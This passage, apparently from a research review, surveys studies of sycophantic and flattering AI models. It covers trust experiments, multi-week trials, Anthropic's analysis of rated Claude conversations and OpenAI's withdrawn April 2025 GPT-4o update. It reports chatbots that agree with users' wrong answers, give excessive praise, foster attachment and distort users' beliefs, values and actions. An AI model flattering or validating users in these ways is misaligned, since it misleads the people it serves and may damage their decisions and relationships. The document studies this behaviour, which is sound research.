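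A rough calculation suggests that, for the complimentary chatbot, reduced irritation raised trust more than reduced authenticity lowered it. Changing stance lowered authenticity by 0.48 points when the chatbot was complimentary and raised it by 0.38 when it was neutral, a difference of 0.86. Sun and Wang estimate that this difference lowered trust in the chatbot's competence by 0.16 points. The complimentary chatbot's share of that loss is about 0.16 × 0.48 / 0.86, or 0.09 points, while reduced irritation raised trust by about 0.25 points. The two estimates come from separate analyses, so comparing them gives only a rough indication. Still, people may have found the complimentary chatbot that changed its stance less authentic than a balanced one and yet trusted it slightly more.

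The effects were also small, and so was the contrast between the chatbots. Participants rated the complimentary version 4.97 for qualities such as warmth and friendliness, and the neutral version 4.81. This makes it hard to draw a conclusion about compliments, because an experiment with a stronger contrast might find a much larger penalty or none.

### A chatbot that agrees with wrong answers

*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) tested trust with factual questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. A hundred people each answered three questions, giving a first answer and then a final one. Between the two answers, they had to consult a chatbot on the first question and could choose whether to consult it on the other two. Half of them used standard ChatGPT, and half used a version instructed never to contradict the user and always to sound enthusiastic.

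In the standard group, 94% of participants used the chatbot and followed it on all three questions, compared with 58% in the sycophantic group. Carro also gave participants a questionnaire about trust before and after the task and told half of each group the correct answer after each question.

| Group | Change in reported trust |
|---|---|
| Standard chatbot, correct answers shown | Rose (p = 0.011) |
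| Standard chatbot, correct answers hidden | Rose (p = 0.030) |
| Sycophantic chatbot, correct answers shown | Fell (p = 0.002) |
| Sycophantic chatbot, correct answers hidden | No significant change (p = 0.26) |

On this questionnaire, people clearly lost trust only when they could see that the chatbot had been wrong. Carro nevertheless concludes that agreement itself caused distrust, citing participants' written comments. Of the participants who never saw the correct answers, 16 used the sycophantic chatbot throughout and followed it every time. Fifteen of them described it as unreliable or inaccurate, and 12 said this was because it agreed with them.

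Those 16 people also show a problem with the measure of behaviour. When a chatbot agrees with everything, following its advice means keeping your first answer. Someone who thought it was useless, but asked it anyway and kept their first answer, would count as trusting it. The 58% figure therefore probably overstates how many people trusted the sycophantic chatbot.

However, other features of the experiment make the distrust look greater than it would be in ordinary use. Carro acknowledges that the chatbot's agreement was highly exaggerated. Participants had to paste in an instruction asking the chatbot to consider their beliefs, and many blamed its odd behaviour on that instruction or on the customised version of the chatbot. Carro also rejected 70 of 170 participants, some because the sycophantic chatbot had malfunctioned and given accurate answers. Such malfunctions could remove people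 only from the sycophantic group, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. Participants could also expect the comparison chatbot to give correct answers, which made it a more attractive alternative than a chatbot that tells users they treated someone badly.

### Visible error or apparent insincerity

The results on trust may conflict because people lose trust when they can see that the assistant is wrong, or when its praise or agreement seems insincere. The experiments that measured trust, belief or reliability differ in both respects.

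| Experiment | Could people see errors? | What might have seemed insincere | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee's trivia games | They knew that errors were possible | Added compliments | Lower |
| Cheng and colleagues' disputes | No | Little | Higher than for a disapproving chatbot |
| Bo and colleagues' debugging | Partly, from poor results | Little | No clear difference |
| Sun and Wang's complimentary chatbot | No | Compliments and a change of stance | Lower through authenticity, higher through reduced irritation |
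| Sun and Wang's neutral chatbot | No | A change of stance | Higher when it agreed |
| Carro's chatbot, answers shown | Yes | Extreme agreement | Lower |
| Carro's chatbot, answers hidden | No | Extreme agreement | No significant change in scores, but hostile comments |

The visibility of errors explains Carro's questionnaire results well. It also explains why people trusted Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic chatbots, since nobody could look up who was right about a quarrel. It can't explain why Lee's players doubted a computer more when it flattered them, because players in both groups knew that it might be wrong. Nor can it explain why Bo and colleagues' students kept trusting the chatbot despite getting poor results. Users seem to lose trust in an assistant after an error only if they blame the assistant for it. Carro's participants had no one else to blame, because they had asked a simple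 question and then seen the correct answer.

Apparent insincerity explains Lee's results and the distrustful comments in Carro's experiment. Cheng and colleagues' first experiment also gives this explanation some support, since a warm, human style reduced the extra trust in integrity that sycophancy produced. The reduction was 0.57 points, so warmth cancelled nearly all of the 0.61-point gain in the table if that gain refers to the neutral style, as it appears to. The confidence interval for the reduction only just excluded zero, but the same combination of warmth and sycophancy looked false to Sun and Wang's participants in an experiment on a different subject.

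Fogg and Nass's flattered participants showed that people don't dislike a machine just because it is insincere, though insincerity alone may make them doubt it. Their results don't conflict with Lee's, because only Lee measured belief.

Both explanations probably describe the same process of discounting, which can be triggered by an obvious error or a gushing manner. The results also depend on which chatbot the sycophantic one is compared with. Cheng and colleagues used a chatbot that disapproved of the user, Sun and Wang a balanced one, and Carro one that gave ordinary factual answers. Sycophancy did best against the least pleasant alternative and worst against the most useful one. These different comparisons would produce much of the disagreement between the results even if users reacted to sycophancy identically in all three experiments.

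One experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could ask people factual questions and vary independently whether the chatbot agreed with wrong answers, whether it paid compliments and whether people then saw the correct answers. They would also need to include a polite, accurate chatbot for comparison. If errors matter most, trust should fall when people learn that the chatbot agreed with wrong answers, whatever its manner. If insincerity matters most, compliments should lower trust even among people who never learn they were wrong.

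In ordinary use, the café owner can notice a gushing manner before reaching the end of the reply, but can't see an error in the sales forecast until the café has been open for some weeks. People who rate an assistant after a short session can therefore mark it down for its compliments much more easily than for its mistakes. A company that responded to these ratings might end up with an assistant that agrees in a calm, professional tone, the version Sun and Wang's participants found most authentic. Of the participants who started with a clear opinion, 73% kept it or held it more strongly after talking to this version, compared with 57% for the neutral chatbot that presented both sides. The average shift was slightly smaller, however, at 0.40 points against 0.45.

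## Trials in which people used flattering or friendly AI for weeks

Two randomised trials have followed people who talked to a friendly or flattering AI model for several weeks. In a British trial, people at first found a friendly model much more engaging than a cold one, but the friendly model lost most of this lead within a month. In an American trial, a sycophantic model kept its lead over a neutral one for three weeks. Neither trial found that people came to prefer the less flattering model.

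### A friendly manner in measured doses

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran the British trial and reported it in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They studied relationship-seeking AI, meaning a model that acts like a friend. Its replies include jokes, claims to have feelings, confidences, signs of personal interest in the user and stories about experiences a model can't have had. For example, it might tell the café owner that it has always dreamed of running a café too.

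Written instructions can make a model behave like this, but only until a user asks it to stop. The researchers therefore altered the internal workings of the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. A language model converts text into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers before it produces each word. From about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one friendly and one distant, the researchers computed another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding the vector to the model's numbers at a middle layer makes friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. Multiplying the vector by a larger number first makes the effect stronger.

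The trial used five doses of steering, from −1 for the coldest model to +1 for the friendliest, with 0 leaving the model unchanged. Simulated users could do little to undo the steering. When they asked a steered model to change its manner halfway through a conversation, its friendliness score moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models given only written instructions.

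Steering the model towards friendliness also made it more sycophantic. Its average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% to 88.6% as the steering dose increased from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. The friendly models in the trial were probably both warmer and more likely to agree with users, so the results can't separate the effects of the two.

### How the friendly model lost its lead

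Of the 2,028 UK adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 stayed until the end. Each talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned half to discuss emotional and personal matters and half to discuss British policy. After every conversation, participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the model was, on scales from 0 to 100.

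After the first conversation, people rated the friendly models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. The friendly models' ratings fell by 0.17 points per session while the cold models' ratings rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from the rise in the cold models' ratings.

People rated friendly and cold models about equally helpful. The difference of 0.22 points could easily be due to chance, and it did not change noticeably over the month. A company that asked users only whether a reply was helpful would have seen no reason to make its assistant friendlier. If it had instead asked whether they enjoyed the conversation, it would have seen a strong reason on the first day but a weak one by the last.

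Kirk and colleagues describe the falling ratings as habituation, and the steady helpfulness ratings support this. If people had begun to see the friendliness as a trick, they might also have rated the advice as less helpful. Habituation could also explain why ratings of the cold models improved, since people get used to mildly unpleasant things too.

However, each participant used only one version of the model, so their standard of comparison may have changed. On the first day, people could judge it only against other assistants they had used, but by the fourth week they may have been comparing each conversation with the previous day's. Ratings of the friendly and cold models would then move closer together even if everyone would still have preferred the friendly one when given both.

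If habituation was the cause, ratings should recover a little on Mondays, after the weekend break. The main analysis fits a straight line through all the sessions, which would hide such a recovery.

Ratings also depended on the subject of the conversation. At first, people found emotional conversations 2.6 points more engaging than political ones, but that gap shrank by 0.22 points per session. Helpfulness ratings for emotional conversations also fell relative to political ones, by 0.28 points per session. This is the only sign in the trial that people came to see the model as less useful. People who discuss their own lives can perhaps more easily notice whether the discussion has changed anything.

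### Why a moderate dose did best

People liked moderately friendly models better than cold or very friendly ones. Engagement peaked at a friendliness dose of 0.5, and people penalised the friendliest model, at +1. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. People may not accept excessive displays of emotion or claims of personal experience from a machine.

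As with Baron's job applicants, people who rate an assistant after brief use should mark it down for overdoing it, which should deter companies from building one as effusive as the +1 model. They would still prefer an assistant at about +0.5, the level that also produced the most attachment.

Assistants on the market seem to be close to that level. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and another model scored the replies for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year, and the typical 2025 model was as friendly as Llama at a dose of 0.28. We can't tell whether user ratings caused the rise, because companies may also have made their assistants friendlier on purpose.

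### Wanting more and liking less

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but smokers may crave cigarettes long after they stop enjoying them. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this split.

The main measure of wanting was how sad participants felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over. Users of the friendly models averaged 6 points higher. Sadness rose by 1.92 points a week across all the models, and it rose faster the friendlier the model was. So people became more attached to the friendly models while finding them less engaging.

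Most of this increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose both the model and a source of income, since the researchers paid £12 an hour plus bonuses for completed weeks. The loss of income may account for some of the general rise, but it can't explain why the friendly models produced more sadness than the cold ones, because everyone received the same pay.

Two other measures gave mixed support. At the end of the study, participants could choose to say goodbye to the model, which took extra unpaid effort, and 44% did. Goodbyes were most common among users of the moderately friendly model but also fairly common among users of the coldest one, so friendly models had no clear advantage overall. The second measure, how likely participants said they were to seek AI companionship in future, showed a clearer difference. Users of friendly models scored 5.83 points higher, after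 adjusting for their answers at the start. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the model's friendliness made no detectable difference to this answer a month later.

The researchers also classified each participant by whether liking and wanting had gone up or down over the month.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
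| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |

Across all versions of the model, most people liked theirs more over time. The worrying group is the 23% who wanted the model more while liking it less. Friendly models increased this share by about 4 percentage points. The share was about 9 points higher among people who discussed emotional matters with friendly models than among people who discussed politics with other models. These figures come from an exploratory analysis that counts only the direction of change, so someone whose liking fell by a fraction of a point is grouped with someone who came to dislike the model.

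People could therefore return more often while enjoying the conversations less. More frequent visits also do not necessarily mean that people benefit more. Over the month, the friendly models had no discernible effect on participants' emotional or social health compared with the cold ones. They did give people a slightly larger mood boost after each conversation, but that boost also shrank.

### Agreement without the friendly manner

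The American trial tested something closer to sycophancy in the ordinary sense. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, varied whether a model affirmed the user's views and reasoning while keeping its instructions about tone the same. Their five studies included 3,075 people and all used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

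The sycophantic model had instructions to agree with users and support their views. The neutral model presented several perspectives without taking sides. Because ordinary models tend to validate users, a second pass removed any validating language left in the neutral model's replies. Two of the studies also included a challenging model, which questioned users' views and offered counterarguments. These studies are better at showing whether people reward agreement or merely dislike criticism than Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels, which had no working neutral condition.

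The researchers first asked 228 people what kinds of support they would want from an AI system or from someone close to them when they needed advice. People wanted much more emotional support and validation from someone close to them than from an AI system, but about the same amount of practical advice from each.

Another 391 people then discussed a real situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral model. The table shows, in Cohen's d, how much more of each kind of support people felt the sycophantic model gave than the neutral one.

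| Kind of support | Advantage of the sycophantic model (d) |
|---|---|
| Validation and recognition of strengths | 0.73 |
| Understanding and care | 0.54 |
| Confidence about what to do next | 0.39 |
| Practical advice and new perspectives | 0.07, not significant |

People therefore felt that the sycophantic model gave them more comfort but no more information. The neutral model had not told them they were wrong, so they liked agreement itself.

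In a third study, 592 people named a friend, partner or relative whom they would normally ask for advice, and then talked to one of the two models. Those who talked to the sycophantic model expected it to take more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). Both effects are small, but someone who feels no need to ask a friend may miss a chance to hear that the assistant was wrong.

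### Three weeks with a sycophantic model

In the longest of the five studies, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to a control group that used none. Those assigned a model had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, each with at least seven turns. They chose from 16 topics in which someone was considering, or had already done, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers designed the topics so that uncritical approval could do some harm.

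People who used the sycophantic model felt more understood by it than the other groups did by theirs. They also found their conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. These differences lasted to the end of the study. Over that time, the feeling of being understood rose slightly among users of the neutral model and more steeply among users of the sycophantic model, although neither model kept any memory of earlier conversations. Other ratings stayed flat or declined slightly.

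The higher helpfulness ratings may not mean that people got better advice. In the one-session study, people thought the sycophantic model gave no more practical advice than the neutral one. Someone who has just described a falling-out with a friend may call a conversation helpful because it was comforting. Helpfulness ratings therefore don't reliably separate the quality of advice from the pleasure of hearing it, at least when the subject is personal.

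Users of the sycophantic model rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral model. They did not spend less time with other people. The researchers' analysis links the lower satisfaction to how close the model came to making participants feel as understood as the people in their lives did. Users of the neutral model felt 0.56 points less understood by it than by other people, while the gap was only 0.13 for users of the sycophantic model.

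The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had preregistered the measure as exploratory, so it deserves less confidence than their main results. If the difference is real, ratings of the assistant would not reflect it, because a person who finds an evening with friends slightly disappointing is unlikely to blame a chatbot. The chief executives in Park and colleagues' study likewise had no obvious reason to connect their companies' troubles with the compliments they had received.

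Rathje and colleagues found that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots strengthened people's belief that they were better than average. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect on this belief or on intellectual humility after three weeks. Conversations about personal dilemmas may raise people's self-regard less than political arguments do, or the boost may fade soon after each conversation.

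### Choosing between three models

In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three models, unlabeled and in random order, and then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic model was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Based on the reported test statistic, about 25% and 20% appear to have chosen the other two models.

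This resembles the side-by-side choices that companies use in training, except that people were judging advice about their own lives. If the same proportions held when people chose between only two models, they would pick the sycophantic model over the next most popular one about 69 times in 100. The ratings in Cheng and colleagues' live chats imply a lower figure, 59 in 100, although people there were comparing a sycophantic model with a disapproving one.

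People who chose the sycophantic model were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging model were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they said their choice gave the most useful advice. So at least some people preferred the sycophantic model even though they could tell it wasn't the best source of objective advice.

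Participants had only three turns with each model, so the 54.6% figure reflects a preference formed after brief use. The researchers did not offer the same choice to people who had used a model for three weeks. Citing the figure as evidence of a lasting preference combines results from two different groups of people.

### Why feeling understood fell in one trial and rose in the other

The British trial also measured whether people felt understood, but the result was the opposite. Perceived understanding fell by 1.7 points a week on average, and fell faster for friendlier models. The two trials differed in many ways.

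| | Kirk and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Friendliness, along with some sycophancy | Agreement, with similar instructions on tone |
| Model | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o |
| Topics | Emotional matters or British policy | Personal dilemmas |
| Country | United Kingdom | United States |
| Comparison | Colder versions of the same model | Neutral model, challenging model or no AI |
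| Conversations | 20 over four weeks | 12 over three weeks |
| Memory of earlier conversations | For half the participants | None |
| When people rated understanding | At the end of each week | After each conversation |
| Pay | £12 an hour, plus bonuses | Median of $12 an hour, plus $10 for finishing |

Flattery alone can't explain why the two trials had opposite results. Perceived understanding fell among users of both cold and friendly models in the British trial, and rose among users of both the neutral and sycophantic models in the American one. Some other difference between the trials must have shifted everybody's answers.

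The topics are a plausible cause. Half of the British participants spent the month debating policy with a model instructed to argue for each proposal, whatever the participant thought of it, which gave them little opportunity to feel understood. The model may matter too, because twenty conversations could expose the limits of Llama-3.1-70B more than twelve conversations exposed the limits of GPT-4o. The questions also differed. People asked at the end of a week may judge whether a relationship is developing, while people asked straight after a conversation can judge only whether the model understood what they had just written.

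Some of the other differences between the trials seem less likely to explain their conflicting results. Pay was similar, so it can't account for much of the conflict, though it limits what we can learn from either trial about people who are free to stop. Whether the AI remembered earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes in the British trial. Britons and Americans may respond differently to effusive AI, but neither trial tested this.

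A second part of the conflict is easier to explain by what the researchers varied. Friendliness made perceived understanding fall faster, while agreement made it rise faster. Users may get tired of hearing a model's stories about its own supposed life, which have little to do with them, but they can bring it a new problem to agree with them about each day. Sun and Wang's participants also rated a chatbot that changed its stance to match theirs as more authentic when it didn't pay compliments. People may therefore lose interest in a warm manner but continue to like agreement. A trial that varied the two separately over several weeks could test this.

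The trials' findings on enjoyment conflict less than they seem to. Ratings of the friendly models in the British trial fell by only about 3 points out of 100 over the month, which is compatible with the flat or slightly declining ratings in the American trial. Much of the narrowing between friendly and cold models in the British trial came from people getting used to the cold ones. People have less to get used to in a neutral model that is already pleasant, so a sycophantic model could keep its lead over it for longer.

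The café owner's ratings of the assistant may fall after a few weeks if it mostly chats about its love of coffee. If it instead calmly endorses each decision about rent, staff and opening hours, the American trial suggests that its ratings would hold steady or fall only slightly over three weeks.

### How a month of use changed people's preferences

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences*, report a study with OpenAI that is more relevant to wanting than to liking. For 28 days, 981 people used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic. At the start and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick both a chatbot and a person.

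| Assigned topics | Chose a chatbot, start → end | Chose a person, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Regular use did not make people less willing to confide in a chatbot, and personal conversations made them more willing. This fits the British finding that using a friendly model for a month increased people's intention to seek AI companionship.

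The link to flattery is weaker, because the study didn't compare a more flattering ChatGPT with a less flattering one. The researchers used software to classify the messages and found that participants whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to choose a chatbot at the end. Each standard deviation more validation went with roughly double the odds, after adjusting for participants' initial preference and assigned topic. But how often participants shared their own problems predicted the choice almost as well. People who share more problems give the model more feelings to validate, so the validation may not have caused the change in preference.

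The sample also favours people who enjoyed the experience. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the researchers kept only those who completed the surveys and used the chatbot regularly. Anyone who tired of ChatGPT and stopped early is missing from the results. The British and American trials lost far fewer people, so they should have less of this bias.

In two shorter experiments in the same paper, Shi and colleagues had people share an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI model or a human stranger. Of those who talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person. But participants answered right after the conversation, and in the British trial a single friendly conversation had no detectable effect on people's intentions after a month, so a lasting change may require repeated use.

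These experiments also show that ratings depend on who gives them. People rated the AI's support clearly above a stranger's only if they had wanted to talk to an AI. An automated analysis found no difference in empathy between the AI's replies to these people and its replies to the others. In the British and American trials, researchers chose each participant's model. Ordinary users choose their own and can switch, so people still using a flattering assistant after a year will tend to be those who like flattery. Their ratings could stay high even if many other users have left.

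### Trust and bad advice

These trials do not test the common claim that people lose trust in a flatterer. Cheng and colleagues asked participants about a model's capability and reliability, but only after one session. Neither the British nor the American trial reports a comparable measure of whether people believed what the model told them, and Shi and colleagues report whom people chose to talk to.

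The closest available measures show no collapse in users' regard for friendly or sycophantic models. In the British trial, helpfulness ratings for friendly and cold models remained similar. Users of friendly models scored slightly higher (by 2.71 points) on a measure that combined using the model's information or advice with wishing they could consult it between sessions. In the American trial, people remained more willing to act on the sycophantic model's advice than on the neutral model's.

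However, willingness to act on a model's advice is a poor test of trust when the model agrees with everyone. If someone already wants to end a friendship and the model approves, following its advice means doing what they were going to do anyway. Carro's measure of behaviour had the same problem.

Participants also had no planned opportunity to find out that the model had misled them. The closest thing in the British trial was a weekly set of links. People who discussed personal matters received links to National Health Service pages, and those who debated policy received links to news coverage from several outlets. Participants could have used the news coverage to check the model's arguments, but the researchers didn't point out specific errors or measure what people thought of the model after reading the coverage.

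The American trial came closer, because participants discussed decisions they might regret. Someone who stopped speaking to a friend in the first week, after the model's replies supported the decision, could have regretted it by the third. But these conversations had no right answers for the researchers to reveal, and three weeks is a short time for such regret to develop.

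## Ratings and launch tests from AI assistants in use

Some users act on an AI assistant's advice, regret it, and return to the same conversation to complain. The trials were too short to include many of these users, but companies' records include some of them. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has studied how these users rate their conversations. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has explained that good ratings and test results led it to release a flattering model, which it withdrew within days.

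### Half a million rated conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The café owner might run into all three kinds:

- **Beliefs:** The assistant assures the owner, on no evidence, that a rival café wrote a bad review.
- **Values:** The owner asks whether risking the family's savings makes them a bad parent, and accepts the assistant's verdict.
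- **Actions:** The assistant writes an angry message to a brother who won't invest, and the owner sends it unchanged.

The researchers sampled 563,612 Claude conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which the user had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Of these ratings, 79.8% were thumbs-up. One Claude model screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe". In a check on 50 conversations, the second model's grades matched a person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time.

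The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user writing that they regretted sending a message. The table compares approval in each group of conversations with the overall average.

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions | Above average for all three |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
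| Signs that the user had acted on the assistant's influence and regretted it | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had taken on a value judgment and later disowned it | Well below average |

### Harm that users can see

The café owner's brother may reply to the angry message within the hour, and the owner knows who wrote it, so the harm and its source are obvious. An owner who wrongly blames a rival for the review sees no harm, because they think they have learned something. If users mark an assistant down only for harm they can see, approval should fall in the first case and stay high in the second. Sharma and colleagues found this pattern, and Carro found a similar one when only some participants saw the correct answers.

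However, the researchers' definitions produce part of the pattern. A conversation counted as a distorted action only if the user expressed regret or recognised that the action didn't reflect their own judgment, and connected it to the assistant. Users who blamed only themselves, as some of Bo and colleagues' students did, would not count. The users who did count had just told the assistant it had led them astray, which helps explain why they often clicked thumbs-down.

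A user could count as having adopted a false belief without regretting it, for example by thanking the assistant for opening their eyes, so the definition favours high approval. The result for values deserves the least weight because the researchers could not find a confirmed example to test the values classifier on.

The ratings therefore fit the idea that users give low ratings only for harm they notice, but they aren't a good test of it. A proper test would compare people who had suffered similar harm but differed in whether they noticed it. The result for false beliefs is still a warning to companies that users can rate a conversation highly even when the assistant has badly misled them.

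### Who clicked, and on what

Users choose whether to rate a conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that those who do may differ from other users, and that they probably rate conversations that were unusually helpful or unusually bad. Regretful users are also easy to miss because the researchers could see only one conversation at a time. For example, someone who sent a message to a brother, lost touch with him and never reopened the conversation would not be counted as regretful.

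It is also unclear what users were rating when they clicked. The researchers classified the whole conversation up to the rated message, and some of the most worrying conversations ran to 100 exchanges or more. A user might have received bad advice about a brother early on and clicked thumbs-up much later for a good soup recipe.

Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and this is the biggest gap in the evidence. People who ask an assistant to confirm their suspicions may be generous raters whatever it tells them. Those who dislike its answers may leave early, and long conversations would then tend to involve people who enjoy them. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subject areas, so the mix of topics is unlikely to explain the result, but users can also differ within a subject.

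These results also do not cover ordinary flattery very well. Sycophantic validation was the main way Claude risked distorting beliefs in the December 2025 sample, which the researchers used to measure how common these problems were. But the ratings analysis covers only moderate and severe cases, such as an assistant confirming a conspiracy theory. The same rules do not count bad advice on subjective matters as distorting beliefs, so calling a weak café plan brilliant would probably count as mild or not at all.

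A company that watches only its overall approval rate can miss a rise in disempowerment potential. In the monthly figures, thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Over roughly the same period, moderate and severe disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations. The researchers couldn't determine why, and the rise in approval may just reflect more capable models.

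### What preference models reward

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models (also called reward models) favoured disempowering replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to provoke such replies and collected 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger groups of these replies. If the model favoured disempowering replies, it should have selected them more often as the groups grew.

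The share of disempowering replies hardly changed. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, did not show the strong preference for such replies that the thumbs data suggested, but it did not reliably disfavor them either.

Some of the replies it favoured were arguably better. In one example, a parent asks how to handle a three-year-old's tantrum over the television being off. Both replies say to keep it off. One gives firm instructions and scored 1.25, while the other adds that the parent knows the child best and scored 0.56. The researchers classed the first as disempowering, but a parent dealing with a tantrum might reasonably prefer it. They acknowledge that their grader was inconsistent and sometimes graded replies differently when they gave identical advice.

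*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper led by Sharma, helped establish the idea that assistants learn sycophancy from human preferences. It found evidence that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it was sycophantic, other things being equal. When users stated a misconception, both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written reply that agreed with it over a correct one.

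In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) revisited the question at Meta using three datasets of human choices. They measured how strongly each reply agreed with the user and, separately, whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

| Collection | Who chose | Preferred reply agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the part of users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
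| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public comparing models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. But much of this agreement was deserved, since the preference for it was often strongest when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the broad claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter is too simple.

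The collections differ most when the user is wrong about a moral or personal matter. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable reply was preferred more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. The gap was 3.4 points in the crowdworkers' collection, while in Community Alignment the less agreeable reply was preferred more often, by 2.3 points. When users made correct factual claims, the more agreeable reply led by about 14 points in both Chatbot Arena and the crowdworkers' collection.

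One would expect this gap if recipients judge flattery more kindly than observers do, because visitors to Chatbot Arena ask their own questions and so have more at stake than crowdworkers. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, similarly suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the request and judges the reply. But the collections also differ in their questions, models and instructions, any of which could explain the gap.

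### How a flattering model passed its tests

OpenAI relied heavily on users' choices between replies well before April 2025. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. Low (2025) posted the report's text under the title *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. In it, people who worked on the model say that ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions trained heavily in this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected when the public compared them with other models. One person described the effect on daily users as a "wow" bump. Some staff warned that relying too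 much on users' choices could make the model unsafe.

For the April update, OpenAI added another reward signal, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that this seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

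The new version did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions before users see it, and in an A/B test with a small number of users. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with over 40 current and former employees. It reported that OpenAI had narrowed many candidates down to a handful, and that one, called HH internally, stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

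The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH, in what the company calls a "vibe check", and thought that something was off. The model seemed too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some testers felt that the model was slightly off, and hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

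OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to choose between favourable numbers and the impressions of a few experts, and it chose the numbers.

The events that followed took less than a week:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began releasing the update, and finished on Friday.
- **The weekend:** Users complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. By Sunday the company had decided that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery.
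- **Monday 28 April:** It began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's explanation is that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's teams concluded more bluntly that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

### What the backlash can tell us

The people who enjoyed HH in the A/B test and those who complained in public may have been different people, and nobody has published ratings that follow the same users from the test to the period after release. We therefore can't tell from this episode whether users enjoyed the praise at first and later tired of it, as the common summary of flattery would suggest.

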